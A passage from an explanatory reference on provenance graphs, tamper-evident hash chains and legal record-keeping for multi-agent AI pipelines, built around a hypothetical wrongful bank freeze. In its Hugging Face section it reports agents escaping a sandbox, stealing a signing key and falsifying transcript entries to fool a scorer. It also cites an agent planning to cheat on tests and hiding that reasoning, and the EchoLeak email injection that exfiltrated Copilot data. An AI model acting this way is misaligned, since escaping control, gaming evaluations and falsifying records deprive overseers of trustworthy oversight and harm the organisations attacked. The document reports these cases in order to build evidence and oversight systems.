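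Recording each step adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and keeps signed records of them, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. But Aegis recorded only the agent making the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation behind it. To preserve that chain, each agent has to pass on information about its own instructions when it delegates work.

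Provenance graphs solve the problem of order by linking each result to what went into it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted a general model for such graphs in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes the model's three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for what happened, including a person, a company or a piece of software. This is a wider sense of "agent" than the rest of this reference uses.

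At Harbour, the debtor's file, the match and the court papers are entities, and searching, approving and filing are activities. The search used the file's details and generated the match, which the filing then used to generate the court papers. Other links connect the search to vendor B's software, and the software to the company it acted for. Anyone holding the court papers can follow these links backwards without reading the thousands of unrelated events in between.

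The delegation link resembles the idea behind vicarious liability. In Moreau and Missier's definition, the party being represented "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". In their example, a student publishes a web page about a university department. It may not matter which student did it, but it may matter a great deal that the department asked. The link has no legal force, and it covers volunteers as well as contractors, so a court would still have to decide what kind of relationship it represents.

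A graph can also overstate what a result depended on. Moreau and Missier point out that an artist may mix a paint and never put it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from every paint in the studio. Similarly, the matching agent might receive a date of birth and ignore it. The record should therefore list everything the agent received and separately identify what it appears to have used. If software follows fixed rules, those rules can show which inputs it used, but for a language model this is often an inference that someone will have to test.

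### Four linked records at Harbour

Suppose the agents at Harbour had kept full records on the day of the freeze. The table shows four of those records for file 4471, with invented details.

| Field | Search request (R1) | Match (R2) | Approval (R3) | Filing (R4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:41 | 10:42 | 11:15 | 11:16 |
| Actor and version | Vendor A's orchestrator, version 3.2 | Vendor B's matching agent, version 5.0, using rule set 12 | Employee 27 of Collections | Filing tool, version 1.8 |
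| Principal | Harbour Collections LLC | Harbour Collections LLC | Harbour Collections LLC | Harbour Collections LLC |
| Authority in force | Manager's grant to find the debtor and prepare a freeze | Orchestrator's grant to search address data for ten minutes | Job role that includes approving filings | Orchestrator's grant to file one freeze after approval |
| Instruction received | Prepare a freeze for file 4471 | Find this name in this city, born 3 May 1971 | Approve or reject, with 900 due today | File against the approved person |
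| Data relied on | File 4471, version 2 | Database entry with the same name and city, born 9 August 1984 | Screen showing name, city and amount owed | Match from R2 and amount from file 4471 |
| Tool called | Matching agent | Address search | Approval screen | Court's filing system |
| Result | Request sent | The woman's name and address | Approved | Accepted, with a court receipt number |
| Human approval | None | None | Opened 11:15:02, approved 11:15:22 | See R3 |
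| Follows from | Manager's grant | R1 | R2 | R2 and R3 |

The woman's lawyer would work backward from the receipt number on the court papers, which leads to the filing record. That record lists Collections as the principal. Its name and address are the same as those in the match record, so neither the orchestrator, which passed the match to the filing tool, nor the tool changed them. The approval record shows that the employee's screen had no dates of birth, so even a careful employee could not have caught the mistake from it.

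In the match record, the date of birth in the instruction differs from the one in the database entry. The search request shows that the orchestrator copied the date correctly from the file. The wrong person therefore first appeared in the output of vendor B's agent, but that agent was using rule set 12, which accepted a match on name and city alone. The agent records can't show who chose that rule. If the configuration history shows that a Holdings employee replaced a stricter rule with this one a week earlier, a court can trace the error to the parent company.

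The filing record follows from both the match and the approval. If each record could link to only one earlier record, this one would leave out either the source of the wrong name or the human check. The principal field is limited because it contains only what somebody entered. Collections could not make vendor B its legal agent, or stop it being one, by typing a name into a log.

### Three formats compared

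Engineers have proposed several standard formats for these records, which differ mainly in whom they are meant to inform. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) focuses on responsibility. It presents a design for checking an agent's actions against legal and company rules while the agent runs. Each log entry contains an "attribution tuple", a fixed list of six items: the chain of principals and agents behind the action, the agent that chose it, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority (the permissions shared by everyone in the chain), and the rules checked with their outcomes.

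The tuple separates the agent that plans an action from the one that executes it, which would help a court distinguish vendor A's role from vendor B's. Besanson also warns of "attribution dilution", where after several handoffs each action may have a known performer but an unclear connection to the original principal. To prevent this, an orchestrator must attach the full records of the agents it uses instead of summarizing them, and the log must be a tree that branches at each handoff.

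A tree shows who gave work to whom, but is less good at showing how information moved. At Harbour, the search and the filing would be separate branches under the orchestrator, so the record would need a provenance link to show that the filing used the search's result. The tuple also has no item for the data, the result or the time a person spent approving. Its chain starts from one originating principal, so it would miss Holdings if the first instruction came from Collections.

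OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for reporting what software is doing, which engineers use to find faults. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the model, the conversation and the data source. Instructions and messages are recorded only if someone switches them on. With the default settings, Harbour's trace could identify the version of the matching agent without showing the date of birth it received. The field for the model's provider can be wrong when requests pass through an intermediary, so a claimant should check it before deciding whom to sue.

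The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions have no field for the principal or the authority. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* notes that the fields identify the software but not the delegation that started it. The conventions are also still changing. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. Two vendors could both follow them and still produce incompatible records.

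*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, comes closer to an evidence format. It requires twelve fields in every record, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action and its outcome. One field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. This matters because a record written afterwards can't prove that anyone checked permission first. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record of the decision before an agent changes anything outside itself, and another of the outcome afterwards.

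The draft's parent field identifies only the previous record in the same session, so it does not show which earlier step caused the current one. Some other fields do connect related steps. A tool's response must refer to the call that produced it, and a delegation record must refer to the new session if the agent splits its work into parallel paths. An investigator could use these references to rebuild part of the causal chain, but not to show that a filing relied on a particular match.

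To protect privacy, Sharif's draft bars raw inputs and outputs from the log, which stores their hashes instead. A firm that wants the originals must keep them in a separate system. If Collections produced the debtor's file in court, the hash could confirm that it was the file the orchestrator had read, but the court could not recover the date of birth from the hash if the file had been deleted. The draft also has no field for the principal or for the time a person spent on an approval. The log does include how long an action took, but for an approval that could include half an hour in a queue.

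Harbour could still reasonably build on the draft, because software that processes the draft's records should preserve unfamiliar fields in the description of an action. Collections could add SARC's chain of principals, the provenance links and the approval times. Vendors A and B would have to use the same additions, and Collections could require this in its contracts with them.

### Records outside the agents' logs

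None of these formats would record why one employee had to approve 900 filings. Even an uninterrupted eight-hour day allows only 32 seconds for each. If Holdings set the target and budgeted for one approver, it had ruled out careful checks before the first match came in. The budget, the staffing plan and any warning from Collections' managers would be better evidence of this than the log.

An agreement between the two companies could show who supplied the staff, who chose the vendors and the terms of the nightly transfers. The vendor contracts would help settle how much control Collections had over the matching and whether vendor A could bring in other suppliers. Each agent record should include the contract number and settings version that applied, so that a lawyer can find the right document years later.

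Ojewale and colleagues would include company decisions in the audit trail. When a firm chooses a model, the trail would record the model's version, the license restrictions, the excluded uses and the person or team responsible. Before release, it would record the test results and known limitations. It would also include waivers, in which someone accepts an exception to the firm's rules. At Harbour, a signed waiver allowing filings without a second search could be the most important document in the case.

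An audit trail should also record changes to an agent's instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. xAI attributed this to a change in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. A log of one conversation would include the strange answer, but identifying who changed the prompt would require a history of its edits.

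Sharif's draft has an entry for configuration changes, with the old and new states and a trigger such as "manual", but no dedicated field for the person responsible. Even a single name may mislead, because a technician at Collections might enter a new matching rule that a manager at Holdings requested by email. The change record should therefore name who requested, approved and made the change, with each person's employer.

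### What investigators need to rerun a step

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of cause for investigators to look for in accidents involving agents: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how it handled the task. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model. An agent also contains ordinary code that prepares the model's inputs and passes its outputs to tools. If that code dropped the date of birth before it reached vendor B's model, the model would appear to be at fault even though the error was in the code.

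Investigators may also need to run the agent again under the same conditions, which requires the exact model version, the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary). It also requires the state of each tool before, during and after the step, since the address database, for example, may have changed by the time of the trial. Ezell and colleagues also want a record of how the agent got access to each tool, such as with the user's password or the developer's. That detail would matter for establishing authority as well as cause.

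"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" separates what a firm should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask, because public reports tend to leave out sensitive details. One of the paper's cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public notices explained what could happen, but to find out why Copilot followed the instructions, investigators would need the email it read, the intermediate prompts, its reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defenses.

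The list is designed to prevent future accidents, so it leaves out some information needed in a lawsuit. It includes anonymized user identifiers, but not who employed the user or who profited from the work. A court would need a way to reverse the anonymization, along with the contracts and budgets.

### What the agent's written reasoning can prove

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, reads like a statement of motive, but it may not be reliable evidence of one. For example, if the matching agent wrote, "The dates of birth differ, but the rule does not require them to match," the trace would appear to show that the agent had detected the difference.

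An agent's reasoning text can reveal its plans. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which one of OpenAI's agents planned in its reasoning to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. Baker and colleagues also found that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the behavior. Ezell and colleagues also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's explanation does not always reflect what produced its answer.

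These findings mean that some parts of the trace are stronger evidence than others. A plan to break a rule, written before the agent breaks it, is useful evidence against the firm that deployed the agent, especially if the agent's later actions follow the plan. An innocent explanation is weaker evidence in the firm's favor, because training may have removed the incriminating text without removing the behavior. A court should therefore ask how the provider trained the model before relying on a clean trace. It should be even more cautious about an explanation the agent gives afterwards, like the written "confession" of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. A model can compose such an account from the visible conversation history, whether or not the account describes what led to its actions.

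The sentence about the dates is strong evidence that both dates had reached the agent and that software could detect the conflict. It would not show that Collections knew about the conflict, because software has no knowledge to impute to the company. But if the approval screen had displayed the sentence to the employee, Collections would have great difficulty denying that it had notice. The record should therefore show who could see the reasoning and who opened it.

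The trace is no better as evidence of purpose. Malice in a wrongful garnishment claim has to come from a person, such as a manager who read repeated warnings about false matches and told staff to ignore them. A court that judged negligence by the objective standards Ayres and Balkin propose would not need to find a purpose. Ezell and colleagues' categories would suit that approach because they classify an agent's errors by what an observer can see, such as overlooking information or misunderstanding its significance, without assuming the agent thinks as people do.

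Firms should keep the reasoning trace with the other records but label it separately, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of what caused the agent's actions. Under Sharif's draft, the log would contain at most a hash of the reasoning, and the firm would have to store the text elsewhere.

### When only the final text survives

People often copy an agent's output into an email or a report, which separates it from the log. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, which hides information about the text's origin in the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that slightly alters its choice of each next word. An auditor who holds all the keys moves through the text a short stretch at a time, finds the key that best fits each stretch, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes.

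In tests with four to six agents, it assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. Two ordinary language models guessing from the wording alone got less than a third right. In a second, harder test, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and tried to find the agent responsible for the failure. Tracing raised the success rate of three methods from at most 4% to between 22% and 24%, so they were still wrong in more than three cases out of four.

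The method works only if every vendor has installed it beforehand and the auditor has the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test whether someone could forge or remove it. The method recovers the order in which agents' passages appear in the text, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked. It also can't identify the principal or the authority behind an action.

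It would probably fail on Harbour's court papers, because the signal builds up over many freely chosen words. The papers are mostly standard wording, and an agent copying a name and address has almost no choice of words. A long letter written by several agents would suit it much better. For a short document like the freezing papers, the receipt number and the records it leads to would be far more useful.

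## Making the record hard to falsify

The receipt number on the freezing papers leads to records that Collections keeps. Collections can change those records, and as a likely defendant it has a motive to. If it added three minutes to the time of one approval, a 20-second glance would look like a careful check. Cryptography can expose such a change if someone outside Collections kept a small piece of evidence from before the change, but it can't show that the original record was true.

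### Linking each record to the one before

A hash chain uses hashes, as the signed grants do, but computes each one from a record and the previous hash together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, Rₙ)

Here Rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record. The fifth hash therefore depends on all five records.

Real hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes, are too complicated to work out by hand, but a toy version has a similar effect. It starts with a hash of zero. For each new record, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number from the record, and keeps the last two digits. The table applies this to the four records of file 4471 and a fifth, the bank's confirmation of the freeze.

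| Record | Number used | Original hash | Hash if R3 says 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, search request at 10:41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| R2, match at 10:42 | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| R3, approval after 20 seconds | 20 | 23 | 03 |
| R4, filing at 11:16 | 16 | 77 | 37 |
| R5, bank's confirmation at 12:05 | 5 | 44 | 64 |

Suppose Collections later changes the approval in R3 from 20 seconds to 200. Anyone who recomputes R3's hash will get 03 instead of the stored 23. If Collections replaces 23 with 03, the mismatch moves to R4, because its stored hash of 77 was computed from 23. Changing R3 therefore invalidates the stored hash of every later record too.

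Collections can get around this by recomputing every hash from R3 onward. The new hashes, 03, 37 and 64, fit the altered record, so a court that saw only this version would find nothing wrong. But if Collections had emailed the original final hash, 44, to vendor B on the evening of the filing, vendor B could show that the chain now ends differently. Someone who had kept only 29, the hash of R2 from before the approval, could not detect the change, because the first two records are still the same.

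The toy function can give different records the same hash. If Collections changed the approval to 120 seconds, the hash of R3 would still be 23, and even vendor B could not detect the change. Designers of real hash functions try to make it practically impossible to find two records with the same hash, and all the methods below depend on their success.

A hash chain preserves only the order in which software wrote the records, so each record needs a separate link to the steps it relied on.

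### Proving one record among a million

Checking one record against a later hash means following the chain through every record in between. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that this might take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events, while the paper's design needed 3 kilobytes. That design builds on the Merkle tree, an older structure that combines hashes in pairs, like the bracket of a knockout tournament.

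For four records, R1 to R4, software first hashes each one. It then hashes the results for R1 and R2 together, does the same for R3 and R4, and combines those two hashes into a root hash. To prove that R3 belongs to the tree, Collections needs to supply only R3, the hash of R4, and the combined hash of R1 and R2. A checker can rebuild the root from these and compare it with a root that an outsider kept.

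Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For 2²⁰ records, or about a million, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, a total of 640 bytes. At 900 filings a day and four records per filing, Harbour would take about 290 days to produce that many records.

The short proof also protects other people's privacy. Collections could prove that the woman's records were in the log without showing her lawyer any other debtor's file, since a hash does not normally reveal the text behind it. But if a record has only a few possible values, such as "approved" and "rejected", an outsider could hash each one and see which matches. Adding a secret random number to every record before hashing prevents this.

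Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the start, a reasonable assumption about a custodian that expects to be sued. Such a custodian could keep two logs, each with a valid tree, and show one to a regulator and the other to a court. Their design therefore includes a second kind of proof, showing that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged. Outside auditors have to request these proofs and compare the root hashes they have received, because a custodian that knows nobody will check can tamper with the log undetected.

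Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses trees of this kind (Nordberg, *Auditable logs?*, 2014). Its logs can be public because the certificates are public. Debt files are private, so Harbour could publish only the root hashes.

The computing load is small. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so it could process a day of Harbour's records in about two seconds.

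### Signatures, timestamps and outside witnesses

A hash doesn't identify who computed it. If Collections signs the root hash every evening, it can't easily deny later that the log is its own. It could still rewrite the log and sign the new version. But anyone who held both signed roots could ask for proof that the later log contains the earlier one, which Collections couldn't provide.

To create a trusted timestamp, a service outside the custodian's control receives the record's hash, adds the time and signs both. This proves that the record existed by then, but not when the event happened or how long the custodian had to edit the record beforehand. If Collections obtained a timestamp every hour, on the hour, it would have had at most 45 minutes to rewrite the 11:15 approval. With weekly timestamps, it could have had days, during which the woman might have complained.

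A witness is an outsider that keeps copies of the hashes. It doesn't need to store or understand the records, so vendor B, a regulator or a commercial service could be the witness. Collections could also print the latest hash on the papers it files, which would put a copy in the court's archive with every filing. Software should send the hashes automatically, because a custodian that chooses when to send them can edit the records first.

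Even if the custodian is honest, a hacker or one of the agents might take over its logging computer. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log designed for this situation. The computer protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Reversing the hash function is impractical, so an intruder who breaks in at 3 p.m. cannot recover the morning's keys and use them to forge the morning's entries. A trusted computer elsewhere keeps a copy of the first key, from which it can compute all the others and check the log.

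The intruder can still write anything from 3 p.m. onward. It can also delete the morning's entries, but the trusted computer's next check will reveal the loss. Schneier and Kelsey would set the interval between checks according to how often they expected break-ins. If the two computers always had a fast, reliable connection, the logging computer could instead send each entry to the trusted one as soon as it wrote it. Harbour's log is small enough to send this way, and doing so would probably be better.

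### What a valid hash does not prove

All these methods protect a record only after software has written it. Kelsey warned in a 2006 message, quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs work only if the logging machine writes accurate entries in the first place. Crosby and Wallach likewise accept that a malicious user of their system could insert garbage.

If Harbour's filing tool had approved the match under employee 27's login, for example, the false entry's hash would still be valid, and a witness could prove only that Collections had not changed the entry since.

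A valid chain doesn't show that the log is complete either. If the matching agent ran a second search through a connection that nobody monitored, the chain would have no record of it. A court should therefore take a successful check as proof that a record has not changed since a particular time, and rely on other evidence to show that it was accurate. The court's own filing system could confirm when R4 happened and what the papers contained, but not how long anyone looked at the approval screen.

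### Keeping the agent away from the recorder

An agent that writes its own log can omit or invent events because of a fault, an attacker's instructions or an attempt to get a better score on its task. A hash can't correct a false entry, so software that the agent cannot change should write the log. This software could run on a separate computer with its own accounts, at a gateway that every tool request must pass through, and allow new entries but no edits.

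The agent should have no access to the key the recorder uses to sign records, because it could use that key to sign false entries that would pass signature checks. The agent may need a different key to identify itself to a bank or a court.

Each record needs a number in an unbroken sequence, so that a jump from 3,104 to 3,106 reveals a missing record. Cutting off the end of the log leaves no such gap, because no later records remain. Schneier and Kelsey's log therefore starts with a message to the trusted computer and ends with a closing entry, and a log without that entry is suspect. An action that never received a number also leaves no gap, but comparing the log with outside totals may reveal it. If the court's system received 901 filings from Collections on a day when the log contains 900, one filing bypassed the recorder.

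Both sides of a handoff should keep a signed copy of what passed between them. If the orchestrator requested a search, vendor A's recorder would store the request as sent and vendor B's would store it as received. If Collections later produced a version with a different date of birth, both copies would contradict it. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each machine also record other machines' latest hashes in its own log, which makes it harder to rewrite one log without also rewriting the others.

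This works best between firms with opposing interests. Vendors A and B would each like to show that the error began with the other, so neither has much reason to help the other falsify a record. Holdings would be a poor witness for Collections because it owns Collections and may be liable itself.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of evidence

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to reconstruct what roughly 1,200 agents had done from records that some of the agents had tried to falsify.

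The first public report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not connect it to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The match between the two companies' records connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, which is a good reason to keep records on both sides of a transaction.

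OpenAI then let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI research groups, examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for what they needed.

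OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but later found that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, that matched a simple search for the message board the agents had used to communicate. To test this larger collection, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that had written them. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. System resets had erased some of the rest, and some transcripts seemed to end too early. The simple search rule and random sample let them measure what was missing, which the first selection had not.

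The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking its computer's clock. They estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long.

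They tested this method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which broadly confirmed the method. But where known times were sparse, estimates could be hours off, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours. The method was accurate enough to reconstruct an attack that lasted several days. At Harbour, a 12-second error could make a 20-second approval appear to have taken 8 seconds or 32, so the recorder has to store exact times from the start.

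Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some cases. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning suggests that these entries were meant to fool the automated scorer of the hacking exercise, not human investigators. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler falsification, but they found no sign that agents had managed to change entries later. The false entries they found were therefore false when first recorded, and a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged. To prevent them, OpenAI would have needed a recorder that the agents could not access.

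OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. If a witness outside OpenAI had received a hash of the board every hour, it would have been possible to check whether the board had been altered.

OpenAI's account of falsification seems to conflict with that of Wijk and colleagues, who did not see OpenAI's report before publishing their own. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, but neither report establishes whether they are. Wijk and colleagues guess that a model checking the agents' work would have used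 transcripts like the ones they received, which makes the difference harder to explain. A court would need both records for the same agent, and someone who could explain how each one worked.

The investigators name other limits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, before agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they point out. They left most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that these agents had misled them. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

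Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt the agents received. Wijk and colleagues only summarize the instructions, which told each agent to attack its target through one specified weakness. A court deciding whether the agents were still carrying out their assigned task would want the full text.

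OpenAI's report reveals more about what the company knew. On 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In a lawsuit, the record of that decision could matter more than any transcript, because courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. OpenAI also reports that agents stole a signing key from one of its internal services and used it to make themselves administrators. The company has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

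### Who should keep the record

OpenAI held most of this evidence, so even independent investigators depended on what it chose to provide. Harbour would have the same problem if Collections kept the only copy. The table compares the alternatives.

| Custodian | Interest in the outcome | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (Collections) | Likely defendant, with a motive to alter or lose records | Low, since it already has most of the data | Debtors' files stay where they are |
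| Provider (vendor A or B) | May want to hide defects or blame another firm | Low for its own part, higher if it also stores the other firms' records | A full copy would show it debtors' files and its competitors' work |
| Third party with full copies | No direct stake, but may depend on whoever pays it | Highest, because it needs storage, security and staff | A single break-in could expose many firms' files |
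| Third party with hashes only | The same | Very low, at 768 bytes a day for one hash an hour | Reveals almost nothing |

Collections should probably keep the full records, since it needs them for its business and no other firm has them all. The vendors would keep their side of each handoff, and an independent witness would receive a root hash every hour. If Collections then changed a record more than an hour old, its records would no longer match the witness's hash. But the witness could not restore records that Collections deleted, or lost when it went out of business.

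For actions that can seriously harm a stranger, such as freezing a bank account, a full outside copy seems worth the extra cost. The third party could store it encrypted, without holding the keys. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the key to each entry depends partly on the entry's type, so whoever controls the keys could let a reviewer read the approvals but not the debtors' files.

A third party's independence also depends on its relationship with the firm it checks. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of its computing services for free. They also say that METR relies on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commercial custodian that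 Collections could dismiss at any time would have an even stronger reason to please it. A contract that Collections could not cancel during a dispute would reduce that pressure.

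## Keeping the record and getting it before a court

Whoever keeps the records also decides when to delete them, and the outside witness's hashes cannot restore deleted records. Even if the records survive, the woman with the frozen account must get them from the companies that hold them and persuade a judge to let a jury see them.

### How long the law makes firms keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can notice new risks or substantial changes and monitor how the systems work. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both retention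 duties cover only logs that the firm controls, so each firm in a pipeline would keep its own logs and nobody would have to assemble the full record.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore release a hiring agent in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and have no duty to keep logs under these articles for years.

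Debt collection is not clearly on the high-risk list, so a European firm like Harbour might owe none of these duties. The Act is also vague about what the logs must contain, except for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognize faces in a crowd. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they checked, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The same list would suit Harbour's matching agent. Other high-risk systems could satisfy Article 12 with a log that omits the principal and the authority behind an action. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, providers must at least give deployers a clear description of how to collect, store and interpret the logs. With that description, a court might not have to rely on the vendor's own engineers to read them.

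In the United States, Collections already has a longer duty. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1006.100 Record retention* requires debt collectors to keep any record that shows whether they complied with the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act until three years after their last collection activity on the debt. They need not create records that they would not otherwise have made, so a collector that records less has less to keep and hand over. For example, Collections must keep images of its approval screens if its software saves them, but the rule does not require it to start saving them.

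The CFPB rule also lets a collector rely on a contractual right to records that another firm holds. In a lawsuit, US courts can order a party to produce documents that it is legally entitled to obtain. If Collections' contract gave it a right to vendor B's search records, it would have to produce them even if they existed only on vendor B's computers.

### How long a claimant has to sue

The three-year rule covers a claim under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which must be brought within one year of the violation. It may not cover a negligence claim, because some states allow as long as six years to sue. England also allows six years for most torts.

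The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, including software, sets longer time limits. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and older ones stay under the 1985 law it replaces. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Claimants sue under that national law, so a lawyer should first check whether the country concerned met the deadline.

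A claimant has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the business that can be held liable. If a victim reasonably learns only in 2029 which vendor in a pipeline supplied the faulty agent, her three years against that vendor start in 2029. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If a firm keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum, even a victim who knew all three facts on the first day could sue two and a half years after the logs were deleted.

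The Directive would probably not help the woman with the frozen account if she lived in Europe. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. A frozen account causes only financial loss, unless the freeze also causes a medically recognized psychological injury. PocketOS could not claim under the Directive either, because only human beings can. The Directive matters more when an agent controls a car or deletes a family's photographs.

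### What ten years of records would cost

Storage costs give Collections little reason to delete early. The four linked records for file 4471 cover only the main steps of one filing. A full log, with every search, retry, tool response and settings check, might have 40 records of 20 kilobytes each, which is roughly 3,000 words of text per record. For a day's filings, that gives:

900 × 40 × 20 KB = 720,000 KB, or 720 MB

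If Collections filed every day of the year, it would produce about 263 GB a year and 2.6 TB in ten years, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A 200-kilobyte image of each approval screen would add a quarter to that. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the text records as they accumulate over the first ten years would cost about $3,200, compared with the $180,000 the woman lost.

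Privacy is a better reason to delete records. After ten years the store would hold records of about 3.3 million filings, many against people who had long since paid, and a single break-in could expose them all.

### Deletion before and after a complaint

US federal courts deal with lost electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A firm must preserve relevant records once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, and the law firm Perkins Coie notes that the rule does not apply where no such duty existed. If it did, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable steps to save the records and whether they can be restored or replaced. When the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order only what is needed to cure that harm.

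The harshest sanctions require a finding that the firm intended to deprive the other side of the information. According to the text on e-Discovery Team, the court may then presume that the lost information was unfavorable to the firm, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the firm.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied that requirement in *Hoffer v Tellone* (2025). A police officer had used a Taser on Hoffer twice, and the video of one use was missing. The officer said that something had overwritten it but could not explain how. The trial judge refused to tell jurors that they could assume the video would have helped Hoffer, and the appeals court agreed, because Hoffer had to show that someone had probably meant to deprive him of it. Cahill's *Second Circuit Says Specific Intent Is Required to Impose Sanctions for Spoliation* (2025) notes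 that even gross negligence is not enough, and that other federal appeals courts are moving toward the same standard. (Spoliation is the legal term for destroying or losing evidence.)

The timing of a deletion could therefore matter more for Harbour than what Collections deleted. If Collections' software erases approval records after 30 days and the woman first complains on day 40, Collections probably had no duty to preserve them for her lawsuit, and Rule 37(e) gives her no remedy. If she complains on day 3 and nobody switches off the deletion, Collections has breached its duty, but only through carelessness, and a judge might let her tell the jury about the missing records. If a Holdings manager cut the retention period from a year to 30 days on day 4, a court could infer intent and apply the harshest sanctions.

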